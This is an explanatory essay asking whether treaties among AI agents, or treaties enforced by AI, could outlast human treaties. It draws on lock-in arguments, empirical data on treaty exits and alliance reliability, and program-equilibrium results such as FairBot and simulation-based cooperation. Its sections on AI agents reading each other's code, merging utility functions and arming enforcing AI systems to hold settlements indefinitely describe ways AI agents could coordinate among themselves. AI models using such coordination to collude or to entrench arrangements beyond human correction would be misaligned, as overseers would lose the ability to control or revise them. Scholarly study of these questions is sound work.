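# Could treaties among AI agents outlast any human treaty?

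## What is the claim, and what would it take for a treaty to last?

A treaty is an agreement between parties that have no ruler above them. States have made treaties for thousands of years, but no court or police force has ever been able to compel a powerful signatory to keep one. Since at least 2008, a small group of writers on artificial intelligence has asked whether AI agents, meaning AI systems that pursue goals over time by acting in the world, would have the same problem. Several of them think not, and claim that agreements among these agents, or agreements that AI systems enforce among states, could last far longer than any human treaty.

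The claim has three parts. First, AI agents might read each other's source code, the program that determines how an agent behaves, and so learn in advance whether the other side will keep a promise. (In present AI models, most of that program lies in the weights, the learned numbers inside a neural network, which are easy to copy exactly but hard to interpret.) Second, the agents might build an enforcing AI that applies the treaty's terms exactly, and give it the power to make them comply. Third, AI agents need not age, die or lose an election, so the party that signed could still be there centuries later with the same aims.

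These advantages correspond fairly well to the ways human treaties fail. Sometimes one side defects, breaking the agreement for its own advantage, and inspection should expose that intention before anyone relies on the promise. Governments that would rather not cheat openly stretch the meaning of a clause until it permits what they want. An exact enforcer would leave less room for that and would also punish plain cheating. Leaders die or fall from office, and their successors feel less bound by a bargain they did not make. Agents that are never replaced would avoid that problem. But none of these advantages obviously helps when one party grows much stronger than the other, when an outsider who never signed appears, or when both sides come to wish they had agreed on something else.

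### Who argues it, and how strongly

Wei Dai posted an early version of the claim to a mailing list in *trade or merge?* (2008), comparing two AIs that want to cooperate with two companies that do. Companies that trade must haggle, enforce contracts and deal with gaps in what each knows about the other, while companies that merge must rely on managers whose interests differ from the owners'. Dai suggested that merging might suit AIs much better, because two AIs could create a third to act for both. Dai later argued more generally, in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, that AIs will probably coordinate more easily and on a larger scale than people can, for instance by combining their utility functions, the formulas that rank outcomes by how much an agent wants them. A full merger leaves one agent and therefore no treaty, but later versions of the argument use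 a jointly built AI as the treaty's enforcer.

The most careful statement of the claim comes from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of very capable AI. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They argue that if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up an institution run by such systems, and gave it the means to defend itself, the institution could pursue its agenda for at least millions of years.

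That is a claim about feasibility, and they mostly decline to estimate how likely anyone is to do it. They are confident that information can be preserved, since error correction and spare copies can keep a digital file intact almost indefinitely, and similarly confident that a dominant institution could fend off disruption. They are less sure that designers could give AI systems the intended goals and then prevent goal drift, an unintended change in what an agent pursues. They discuss bargains between rival powers only briefly, in a passage they label speculative. They suggest there that parties who disagree could design AI systems that embody a compromise, then arm those systems to enforce it.

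In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), Will MacAskill makes the bolder claim that two countries could sign treaties that AGI enforces and that bind indefinitely, provided each can verify that the other's military and police AIs are loyal to the treaty. He calls such verification possible "in principle at least", but it would need advances in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. He expects both countries to want some AGI-enforced treaties, to avoid the waste of war, but not necessarily everlasting ones.

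Other supporters are less certain. Fin Moorhouse's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (Forethought, 2026) considers a deal between the United States and China to share future resources, possibly with AI systems among the enforcers, and is unsure but "more hopeful than not". The forum essay *Freeing Thucydides* envisages AI systems that control weapons and follow a fixed set of rules forever, which no human institution can offer. It guesses that AIs could construct such deals, but is "not confident". Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* makes the point about turnover most plainly. It argues that AGI systems have no natural lifespan, that they may be as easy to copy as other software, and that it may be possible to reset them if their goals drift.

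In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Anni Leskelä reviews the ways AI systems might bind themselves and finds potentially serious drawbacks in every one. In *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well*, Jonathan Paulson more bluntly compares AIs reading each other's code to humans looking at each other's MRI scans.

These writers differ on who the parties to the treaty are. For MacAskill and Moorhouse, the parties are states, and AI systems enforce their agreements. *Treaty-Following AI*, a legal proposal, also treats states as the parties. Under it, an AI agent would carry out its government's instructions except where they would breach a designated treaty. States that bind themselves this way may gain exactness, but they still have elections and coups, and a government has no source code for others to inspect. All three advantages apply together only when AI agents are themselves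 the parties.

### Why a promise is not enough

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard model of the problem. Two players each choose whether to cooperate (keep the bargain) or defect (break it), without knowing the other's choice. Each cell gives the row player's points first, then the other player's.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

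Defecting earns a player 5 points rather than 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the other defects. Since defecting is better either way, two players who each reason correctly end up with 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by both cooperating. Talking beforehand does not help, because a promise doesn't change the payoffs.

The players lack a credible commitment, which is a promise that others have good reason to expect the promiser to keep, even when the promiser would gain by breaking it. Leskelä gives the example of a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window makes a credible commitment not to swerve.

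In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a penalty can have the same effect. If an enforcer takes more than 2 points from anyone who defects, cooperation becomes the better choice whatever the other player does. If the enforcer catches only half of all defections, the penalty has to exceed 4 points. Better detection therefore allows milder punishment, which is one reason inspection and enforcement belong together in the argument.

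States have no such enforcer, yet many of their treaties hold, partly because the parties expect to deal with each other again. If each player cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever, a cheat gains 2 points now (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 points in every later round (1 instead of 3). Cheating is a net loss once a player values a point next round at more than half a point now. Moorhouse builds one possible design on this logic, in which two powers grow at the same pace and each retaliates against the other's small violations. The design fails if a single defection can be decisive, because a cheat who wins outright faces no later retaliation.

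That possibility leads to what political scientists call a commitment problem, in which both sides would gain from a bargain but one cannot give the other good reason to trust that it will keep the bargain later. *Freeing Thucydides* describes a rising state facing a declining one. The rising state may sincerely offer good terms today, but it cannot bind the stronger state it will be in twenty years, so the declining state may prefer to fight while it still can.

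### Three ways for a treaty to last

A treaty can stay in force on paper, its parties can keep obeying it, and its effects can persist, but these don't always happen together. The Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, in which states renounced war as an instrument of national policy, remains in force, although many of its signatories were fighting each other by the end of 1941. SALT II, the American–Soviet arms treaty of 1979, never entered into force, yet both governments broadly kept to its limits for several years.

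A treaty's effects can outlast both its text and the parties' compliance with it. MacAskill considers a future in which star systems are far easier to defend than to attack, so whoever receives one in the first allocation can hold it indefinitely. A treaty that allocated those systems could lapse the day after the last settlers arrived and still determine who owned each one a million years later.

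The term lock-in covers effects of this last kind. Finnveden and colleagues say a feature of the world is locked in at a given time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. They prefer this to an older definition from the philosopher Toby Ord, under which key features become almost impossible to change. Their objection is, in effect, that Ord's definition leaves unclear who must find change impossible. A ruler, for example, might be able to repeal a law but certain never to want to. Oddly, under their own definition human extinction counts as lock-in, while a treaty could survive for a thousand years without locking anything in if its survival was uncertain throughout.

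The claim that treaties among AI agents could outlast human ones is mainly about how long the agents would obey them. The easiest facts to collect about treaties between states are their start and end dates, which show how long a treaty was formally in force but not whether the states obeyed it. A comparison has to allow for this difference.

### The arithmetic of a long life

A treaty's hazard rate, *h*, is the chance that a treaty still in force ends within the next year. Suppose *h* stays the same from year to year. The treaty then survives *t* years with probability (1 − *h*)^*t*. Its half-life, the age it has an even chance of reaching, is roughly 0.69/*h*, so a hazard of 1% a year gives a half-life of about 69 years. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the hazard has to be about 7 in 10 million a year.

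Hazards from separate causes roughly add up when they are small. For example, a treaty might have a total hazard of 2% a year, with 0.8 percentage points from succession, 0.4 from reinterpretation and 0.8 from shifts in power. These numbers are illustrative, and they leave out plain cheating on the assumption that inspection has already dealt with it.

| Causes removed | Yearly hazard | Half-life | Chance of lasting a century |
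|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | about 35 years | 13% |
| Succession | 1.2% | about 58 years | 30% |
| Succession and reinterpretation | 0.8% | about 87 years | 45% |

If agents abolished succession and reinterpretation altogether, the treaty's half-life would be two and a half times as long. That is a large gain but nowhere near a million years, because shifts in power would still limit the treaty's lifespan. To reach a million years, the agents would also have to cut the hazard from those shifts by a factor of about 11,500. The order of removal matters too. Removing succession first adds 23 years, and then removing reinterpretation adds 29, even though succession was the bigger hazard, because less total hazard is left by the second step. Each removal adds more years when the others have already been made, and all of them add little while one large cause remains.

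The remaining cause probably won't stay the same size either. Wars and major shifts in power come largely from social and technological change, and Finnveden and colleagues expect AGI to speed up both. *Freeing Thucydides* also concedes that faster change usually makes commitment problems worse, though its author thinks it also raises the pressure to negotiate. If the 0.8% tripled to 2.4% a year, the half-life would drop to about 29 years. The treaty would then have a shorter life expectancy than the human treaty in the first row, even with signatories that don't die and an exact enforcer.

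A treaty would be more likely to last if its hazard fell with age. MacAskill describes a process he calls "lock-in escape velocity", in which leaders who are very likely to hold power for ten years use that time to secure the next twenty, then use the twenty to secure forty, and so on. Suppose, again for illustration, that each stage has a 96% chance of success. Seventeen stages cover about 1.3 million years, and the chance of completing them all is about one half. The hazard would be roughly 0.4% a year in the first decade, which is low but not unrealistic, and would then have to halve each time the treaty's age doubled. MacAskill is describing the leaders of a world government, whereas two treaty partners would have to agree on each extension, and either might use the time in between to gain an advantage over the other.

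## How long do human treaties last, and what ends them?

States seldom withdraw from treaties. In *Damaged Relations*, Schmidt searched the United Nations Treaty Series, the public register of treaties, for 1945 to 2010 and found 2,579 multilateral treaties (those among three or more states) that at least one state had ratified, or formally accepted as binding. States ratified these treaties 74,255 times and withdrew 1,430 times. Schmidt classes only 572 of the withdrawals as unilateral exits, in which one state left while the others stayed bound. That is about one unilateral exit for every 130 ratifications.

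An older count looks much worse. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer 2005) reports 1,547 denunciations (formal notices of leaving) and withdrawals between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications, or about one exit for every 21 ratifications. From 1975 onwards, a state left a multilateral treaty every ten days on average.

The two scholars found similar numbers of departures, 1,430 and 1,547. Much of the gap between their results arises because Schmidt then excludes every departure that states coordinated. For example, the members of the Warsaw Pact all left together when they dissolved it in 1991. A state that ratifies the International Labour Organization's convention on the minimum working age automatically leaves nine older agreements. Greece quit several economic treaties in 1981 because it was joining the European Economic Community, which already belonged to them. Helfer describes such exits,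 along with "housekeeping" ones in which a foreign ministry withdraws from obsolete treaties, but counts them with the rest. The two scholars also start from different totals of ratifications, probably in part because Schmidt's total includes accessions, acceptances and successions.

Exits are not always easy to classify as cooperative or contentious. When the World Trade Organization replaced the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade in the 1990s, states left the agreement as they joined the organization. Schmidt treats this as cooperative. Helfer describes the United States and the European Communities using their exit to force developing countries into a package of obligations that suited the two powers. So 572 may be a little low as a count of contentious exits, but it is much closer than 1,547.

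### From exits to a hazard rate

Helfer's figures allow a rough estimate of the hazard rate, the chance that a given state will leave a given treaty within a year. In ten of the twelve five-year periods between 1945 and 2004, departures equaled 0.5% to 1.3% of all ratifications accumulated by then. The hazard rate in those periods was therefore between 0.1% and 0.26%. At that rate, half of all memberships would end within roughly 270 to 690 years.

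Of the 265 multilateral treaties that states concluded between 1945 and 1949, only 37 had received a denunciation by the end of 2004. A treaty's chance of losing its first member was therefore about 0.25% a year, and at that rate it would take about 260 years for half of the treaties to lose a member. The average treaty in Schmidt's data has around 25 members. If each had an independent 0.1% chance of leaving every year, the first departure would come about ten times sooner than that rate implies. Departures must therefore be concentrated in a few unpopular treaties, and Schmidt's 572 unilateral exits did come from just 222 treaties.

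These hazards are low, and states' record of keeping treaties is better than talk of broken promises suggests. Anyone who argues that AI agents would keep treaties longer has to show that the agents would beat this record.

The register makes states look more faithful to their treaties than they are, because a government that stops obeying a treaty without filing a notice is never counted as an exit. Schmidt checked the first exit from each of 222 treaties and found that all but two followed the treaty's own rules on timing. The exceptions were Britain, which gave four days' notice instead of three months when it left a European agreement on visas for refugees in 2003, and China, which gave none when it left the International Rice Commission. Such high compliance probably means that the register misses the worst cases. Helfer also leaves out bilateral treaties, the kind that two AI agents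 would make with each other. Exits from these are much more numerous, and one party's exit ends the whole agreement.

Some exits, though, are temporary. In the 1950s the Soviet Union and eight allies left the World Health Organization (WHO), and Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland left UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency. Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965. None of these organisations had a clause permitting exit, but the states left anyway. Helfer reports that they all came back within a few years and went along with the fiction that they had only stopped participating for a while. Often they paid part of their missed dues.

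The subject of the treaty matters as well. Schmidt's counts give the following picture, in which some treaties fall under more than one heading.

| Subject | Treaties | First unilateral exits | Share of treaties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 244 | 9 | 4% |
| Environment | 454 | 39 | 9% |
| Economics | 1,049 | 121 | 12% |
| Human rights | 396 | 77 | 19% |

Security treaties, which most resemble a bargain between armed AI agents, have the fewest withdrawals. One explanation is that leaving directly harms the other members, who then have reason to retaliate. A less comforting explanation is that a state can break a security treaty without withdrawing from it.

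### Do allies turn up?

Military alliances help separate these explanations, because war tests whether allies keep their promises. In *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, Leeds (2003) found that states honoured about 75% of the alliance commitments that wars triggered between 1816 and 1944.

Two studies in the 1980s found that allies honored their alliances in 27% and 23% of cases. Storm (2023) explains in *Measuring alliance reliability*, a review for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, that those studies asked only whether an ally joined the war. Many alliances don't require that. Some commit their members to consult each other or stay neutral, and others apply only to a particular enemy. The United States limited its duties under the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization to communist aggression, so the treaty did not oblige it to defend Pakistan against India in 1971. When Leeds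 and colleagues compared what each ally did with what it had promised, the rate roughly tripled.

The estimated share of alliance commitments kept in war fell again, to 50%, when *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war* (Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, 2018) extended the data to 2003. The extra years account for most of the drop. For defence pacts, Storm gives the paper's overall rate as 41.18% and counts 59 tests before 1945 and 43 from then on. Storm also quotes a rate of 13.95% without saying which years it covers. It almost certainly describes the later tests, because 6 out of 43 is 13.95%. If so, allies kept 36 of the 59 earlier commitments, and the rate fell from 61% before 1945 to about 14% from 1945 onwards.

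Storm gives good reasons not to read that as a collapse. The data cover only wars between states with at least 500 battle deaths in a year. Such wars tested 53% of the defence alliances active before 1945 but only 19% of those active afterwards. An alliance so credible that nobody attacks its members never enters the sample. NATO, for instance, doesn't appear, and its members have invoked their collective defence clause only once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which no state carried out.

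An ally must also join the fighting, with at least 1,000 troops or 100 battle deaths, to count as having kept its commitment. By this standard the United States kept none of its alliance commitments between 1945 and 2003. Storm traces that result to five occasions. One is the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958, when American warships escorted Taiwanese supply convoys but did not join the war. Two more come from the 1969 war between Honduras and El Salvador. The United States had promised to defend both countries, so it could not have kept one promise without breaking the other.

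The latest estimate falls between the earlier ones. In *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* (2025), Chiba, Johnson and Leeds estimate that members fulfilled about two-thirds of alliances over two centuries. They too find that alliances were less reliable after 1945, especially those with several members, but they trace the lower figure for alliances with several members to a few closely related cases.

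I would not put much weight on the exact rate.

 

Allies broke between a quarter and a half of the commitments that wars tested, depending on how researchers code the cases. That is a very poor record compared with an exit rate of a fraction of one per cent a year. An alliance can stay on the treaty register for sixty years and still fail when a member needs it.

Leeds also found that states were much more likely to break an alliance commitment when their power or their way of making policy had changed since they signed. Major powers and non-democracies broke commitments more often because, Leeds argues, doing so hurts them less. Nieman and Gibler disagree about democracy, arguing that a state's strategic environment, meaning the threats and rivals around it, predicts reliability better than its form of government. In both accounts, changes in relative power or outside threats are among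 the main reasons states break alliances.

### New leaders and old promises

The argument for long-lived AI treaties relies on the idea that successors don't feel bound by agreements they did not make. If that were true of successors in general, democracies would make poor treaty partners, because they change leaders often.

Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, examined whether governments ended bilateral alliances early between 1919 and 2001 when a new leader drew support from different groups in society than the old one had, as when a labour party replaces a business party. Such changes were associated with governments ending alliances before their scheduled date in non-democracies, but not in democracies.

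Leeds and Mattes (2022), in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, later extended the test to United Nations votes, economic sanctions and trade. Democracies were again more consistent on votes and sanctions. They were no more consistent on trade, where policy changed under both kinds of government when a leader came to power with a new coalition of supporters. Trade creates obvious winners and losers at home, so such a leader has more reason to change policy.

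Mattes (2023), in *Why U.S. Foreign Policy Is More Consistent Than Is Generally Assumed*, offers two explanations for the steadiness of democracies' foreign policy. A democratic leader needs the support of a large part of the population, so the supporters of one leader overlap with those of the next. A military ruler, by contrast, may depend on a few officers, and the next ruler on different ones. Legislatures, courts and civil servants can also constrain democratic leaders who want to break with existing policy. For example, when South Africa's government tried to leave the International Criminal Court, a court ruled that it needed parliament's approval first.

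A rival explanation is that democracies keep their promises because they make easier ones. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2015), in *Careful Commitments*, examined alliances from 1815 to 2003 and found that democracies allied with one another were more likely to promise only consultation. When they did promise defence, they were more likely to limit the circumstances in which they would have to fight. Leaders who expect voters to punish a broken promise are careful about what they sign. It is therefore hard to tell how much of a democracy's good record comes from institutions that hold it to its word and how much comes from making easier promises.

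Turnover endangers a treaty only when power passes to people with different interests and little restrains them. An AI agent that is never replaced would avoid this danger, but a state with overlapping coalitions and an obstructive parliament already avoids much of it. The agent's permanence is therefore most of an advantage when compared with dictatorships.

Mattes also warns that polarisation could shrink the overlap between one leader's supporters and the next's until each government sets out to undo what the last one did. Democratic backsliding weakens the courts and legislatures that make this harder. The data behind the reassuring results end in 2018 at the latest.

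### What it costs to leave

Schmidt measured how a state's former treaty partners react when it quits by comparing two groups of states before and after each first unilateral exit. One group belonged to the treaty, and the other did not but resembled the first in trade, power, form of government and past dealings with the exiting state. If both groups had cooled equally toward the exiting state, the cause might have been a general loss of reputation or some wider political change.

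Only the treaty's remaining members became less likely to join agreements with the state that had left. Over the seven years after an exit, they joined 7.9% fewer such agreements than the comparison group's behaviour would have predicted. The gap was 5.3% after one year and peaked at 9.8% after four. For a typical treaty with 25 remaining members, Schmidt calculates that this means 339 ratifications over seven years instead of 368.

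The penalty was larger when a major power left, when the treaty had many members, and when the treaty was the founding charter of an international organisation. Exits from security and economic treaties also damaged cooperation on other subjects, far more than exits from environmental and human rights treaties did.

In 1966 Charles de Gaulle withdrew France from the NATO agreement on the status of allied forces and told American troops to leave. President Lyndon Johnson ordered American officials to avoid reprisals, but some of them and their West German colleagues pressed for tougher terms anyway. NATO members joined fewer agreements with France until de Gaulle's death in 1970, and by 1972 the rate had recovered. States outside the alliance mostly kept quiet, but the Soviet ambassador offered France a treaty.

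Across all the exits, Schmidt finds that the penalty hardly depends on whether the leader has changed. France may be unusual if, as the recovery might suggest, the allies were punishing de Gaulle personally. A successor seems to face the penalty for a predecessor's broken commitment, which gives even short-lived governments some reason to keep old promises.

The penalty of losing 29 ratifications out of 368 could well change a government's decision about a fishing quota, but it would not stop a government that believed its survival was at stake. An enforcing AI is supposed to fix this weakness.

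### A very old treaty and some short-lived constitutions

England and Portugal formed an alliance in 1373 and confirmed it in the Treaty of Windsor in 1386. People often call it the oldest alliance still in force, but an alliance can remain in force even if the parties don't always keep it.

From 1580 to 1640 the king of Spain also ruled Portugal, and the Spanish Armada sailed against England from Lisbon in 1588. An English fleet attacked Lisbon the following year. England and Portugal made a new treaty in 1642, after Portugal had regained its independence. British troops defended Portugal against Napoleon, but in 1890 Britain threatened its ally with force to make it give up a claim to the land between Angola and Mozambique. In 1943 Winston Churchill invoked the treaty of 1373 to obtain bases in the Azores, and Portugal agreed, though it was neutral in the war. When India seized Goa from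 Portugal in 1961, Britain declined to fight.

England and Portugal kept their 1373 treaty when it suited them both and ignored it at other times, so neither had any reason to repeal it. It lasted partly because it required little of them in most years. Portugal has since been a monarchy, a republic, a dictatorship and a democracy, and each new regime kept the alliance.

One surviving treaty is weak evidence about treaties in general. If treaties had always ended at the 1945–2004 rate of 0.25% a year, about one in five would last 650 years. But hardly any medieval treaties are still in force, and many of the states that signed them no longer exist. The period from 1945 to 2004 was fairly settled, so it would be rash to project its low rate over centuries.

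National constitutions are a useful second comparison because they are bargains over who holds power, backed by courts and police. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton estimate that constitutions since 1789 have a life expectancy of about 19 years. That means a constitution has around a 4% or 5% chance of ending each year, far above the rate at which states leave multilateral treaties.

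The contrast probably reflects the stakes. A treaty on road signs gives no one a reason to seize power, but a constitution decides who rules, and those who lose under it may want to overthrow it. An enforcer is therefore not enough to make an agreement last, since factions often fight for control of the enforcer. A long-term settlement dividing power and resources between AI agents would be more like a constitution than a typical treaty in the UN's register. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton also found that constitutions tend to last longer when they are easier to amend.

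### The exits of 2025 and 2026

Several prominent treaties have lost members or ended since these datasets closed. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It allowed one extension of up to five years, which the two governments had used in 2021. On-site inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, a year into its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Neither country formally withdrew from New START, so a count of withdrawals would not include it.

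Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in the summer of 2025 that they were leaving the 1997 convention banning anti-personnel landmines. Their exits took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. Lithuania had already left the convention on cluster munitions in March 2025. All five countries border Russia or its ally Belarus, and all cited the military threat. Russia never joined the landmine convention, so the five had given up a weapon that their most dangerous neighbour had kept. They had not fallen out with the other members, about 160 of which remain, but the threat from Russia had made the ban riskier to keep.

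The United States left the WHO on 22 January 2026 and the Paris climate agreement five days later. It has given notice to leave UNESCO at the end of December 2026. In January 2026 President Donald Trump ordered withdrawal from dozens of other international bodies and from the 1992 UN climate convention, which the Senate had approved.

Succession is the obvious cause here. Barack Obama brought the United States into the Paris Agreement in 2016, Donald Trump left it in 2020, Joe Biden rejoined in 2021, and Trump left again. This is close to the pattern Mattes feared, in which each government undoes the work of the last. It shows that a democracy can repeatedly reverse its commitments when its parties are far apart and a president can act alone. It doesn't overturn the findings on alliances, which concern a different kind of commitment and a much longer period.

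### Which causes matter most

Any ranking of why states leave treaties is rough because, as Helfer notes, the registers rarely give their reasons. Most recorded withdrawals are coordinated between states, usually because the treaty is obsolete or they have replaced it. Of Schmidt's 1,430 withdrawals, 858 (60%) were not unilateral, and most of these are better described as renegotiation than as breakdown.

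Shifts in power and in outside threats are probably the most important causes of real breakdown. Leeds found that changes in power predicted broken alliances, Nieman and Gibler consider the strategic environment the most important factor, and withdrawals from the landmine treaty fit the same pattern. Changes in who governs come next, but mainly where the new rulers answer to different people and face few constraints. Routine changes of leader matter much less.

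It is hard to tell how often treaties fail because of cheating or self-serving interpretation. The alliance studies show that states often fail to do what they promised, but don't separate allies that never meant to fight from those that changed their minds or found a convenient reading of the text. Inspection would help most against allies that never meant to fight, and nobody knows how common they are.

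## Why would reading each other's source code help agents keep a bargain?

A state that never intends to defend its ally can sign the same treaty as one that does, and the ally finds out only when war comes. If two AI agents could read each other's source code before either relied on the other, each could examine the procedure that will decide whether the other keeps its promise.

Reading each other's source code allows agents to make conditional promises, though it doesn't remove the temptation to cheat. Suppose one player in the Prisoner's Dilemma binds itself to cooperate unconditionally. The other player can then defect and collect 5 points instead of 3, so the promise only makes the first player easy to exploit. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) makes the general point that an unconditional commitment cannot overcome the dilemma but a conditional one can.

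The useful promise is "I will cooperate if you will". When two people say this to each other, it doesn't determine whether they will cooperate, because each is waiting for the other and can't see how the other will decide. Game theorists defined the promise exactly by having computer programs play the game.

### Programs that read programs

In a program game, each player writes a program instead of choosing a move. Each program receives the other's source code as input and then cooperates or defects. As before, each player scores 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the other scores 0. A set of programs is a program equilibrium if no player would score more by replacing only its own program.

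Economists described such games in the 1980s. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, named the idea and developed a general theory of it. The paper had the internet in mind, where users might send programs to a shared computer to run on their behalf. Tennenholtz's program for the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects.

If both players submit this program, the texts match and each player scores 3. If one player submits something else, the texts don't match, so the other player's program defects, and the player who switched scores 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating. Nobody can get the 5 points, because the program cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, which also cooperates. Neither player can gain by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

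Two programs that cooperate only with copies of themselves can cooperate even in a game they play only once, because the penalty for cheating comes in the same round as the cheating.

But a trivial rewrite breaks the arrangement. One programmer might leave an extra space in the text. Another might write "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise cooperate", which is the same rule in a different order. Either change makes the texts differ, so both programs defect and each player gets 1 point, even though both players wrote programs meant to cooperate.

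Treaty partners could avoid this by agreeing on the exact text of their programs beforehand. Caspar Oesterheld, who studies program games at Carnegie Mellon University, agrees in an interview with Filan (2026), *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, but thinks such coordination would be hard when people write complicated programs independently and at different times. Two powers might make this easier by handing all decisions about the treaty to one short program. But any security fix or move to a new programming language would change the text, so both sides would have to make every update at the same moment, and a treaty meant to last for centuries would need many updates.

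### Cooperation by proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes programs that can cooperate without being identical. The basic one, FairBot, searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Differences in spacing or word order between the two programs don't matter, because the proof is about what the other program will do.

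When two such programs meet, each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) report asking about 100 computer science students and faculty what would happen. After five minutes of discussion, around 95% guessed that both proof searches would fail and both programs would defect. Most of them imagined an endless regress, in which the first program must prove that the second proves that the first proves, and so on, so that no finite proof could be long enough.

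In fact, both programs cooperate. The argument relies on a sentence that refers to itself, which logicians have a standard way of constructing.

1. Take the sentence "If this sentence has a proof, both programs will cooperate", and call it *L*.
2. Suppose that *L* has a proof. Checking a proof is mechanical, so there must also be a proof that *L* has a proof. Together, these two proofs give a proof that both programs will cooperate.
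3. Each program is searching for a proof that the other will cooperate. If the proof in step 2 exists, both programs find it, and both cooperate.
4. Steps 2 and 3 show that if *L* has a proof, both programs will cooperate. But that is exactly what *L* states, so steps 2 and 3 are a proof of *L*.
5. *L* therefore has a proof, and it follows from steps 2 and 3 that both programs cooperate.

Step 2 supposes that *L* has a proof and step 4 provides one, so there is no need to assume that either program will cooperate. The argument also avoids the regress because it doesn't follow each program's reasoning about the other.

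The logician Martin Löb proved the general result, now called Löb's theorem, in 1955. It applies to formal systems, which are fixed sets of axioms and rules for proving statements about numbers. If such a system can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true", then it can prove *P* itself.

A system usually cannot prove the "if" part. For example, because 0 = 1 is false, proving "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" would require the system to prove that it never proves 0 = 1, which amounts to proving that it is free of contradictions. Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent system of this kind can do that. The "if" part can be proved for the two programs because their designers wrote them to cooperate if they find a proof that they will cooperate.

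Barasz and colleagues credit the first proof to Vladimir Slepnev. They extend it to programs in different programming languages, and to some that use different formal systems. Their idealised programs can search for ever, which no real program can do. Critch and colleagues therefore study programs that look only for proofs up to a fixed number of characters, and show that two such programs still cooperate if the limit is high enough.

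Such a program cooperates only after proving that the other side will cooperate, so no defector can exploit it if its rules of proof are sound. No opponent can score 5 against it, so the best possible reply earns 3, and two of these programs form an equilibrium just as two copy-matching programs do.

A small change to the rule reverses the result. A program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect seems friendlier than FairBot, but two such programs defect against each other. The five steps work equally well with "defect" in place of "cooperate", so the programs prove that they will both defect. Critch and colleagues warn that something similar could happen to human institutions. If two institutions cooperate only because neither understands the other well enough to predict a defection, making them more transparent to each other might end the cooperation.

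Critch and colleagues left open what happens when the suspicious program meets the trusting one. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) settled this with a computer-checked proof in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other and any proof into another proof of the same length, so the two programs must make opposite moves. The suspicious program never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects, scoring 5 while the trusting program gets 0. An agent that plans to let others read its code should therefore require evidence that the other agent will cooperate, rather than settle for a lack of evidence that it will defect.

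### Cooperation by simulation

Proofs work best on programs with a clear logical structure. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) points out that if the other program is a large neural network, it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about what it will do. This is a serious drawback because today's AI agents run on large neural networks. However, one program can run another without understanding it.

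A program can run its opponent's code and copy the move it produces. But if both programs do this, each keeps running the other and neither ever produces a move. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solves this with a program that has a small probability of cooperating without running its opponent's code. Otherwise, it runs that code and copies the result.

When two of these programs meet, each may simulate the other, which may simulate the first in turn, but every run has the same small chance of ending the chain. If that chance is 1%, the chain contains 99 simulated runs on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each earlier one copies the move of the program it simulated. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games in which a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move.

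The chance of cooperating outright has to be small enough that a program can't gain by defecting. If it is 1%, a program that always defects averages 1.04 points, far below the 3 it could have had by cooperating. With the payoffs used here, the chance can be as high as one in three. Above that, a program can score slightly more than 3 by defecting occasionally. For example, if the chance is 40%, a program that cooperates five times in six averages about 3.02.

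*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that the simulating program and FairBot cooperate with each other despite using quite different methods. The copy-matching program cooperates with neither. The compatibility of the first two makes it more plausible that agents from separate developers could cooperate. Two rival powers would not need to agree on a text, or even a method, as long as each built an agent that rewards cooperation it can confirm.

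Simulation is harder in a treaty among three or more parties. With three, each program has to run two others, each of which runs two more, so the number of simulations can grow without end. A program could pick one of the others at random and simulate only that one, but then it might not be able to identify whom to punish. If it sees the second party defect, that party may be cheating, or it may be punishing the third party for cheating. Cooper and colleagues solve the problem by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers, so that their simulations stop together. They prove that without the shared list, simulation cannot sustain every bargain that copy-matching can.

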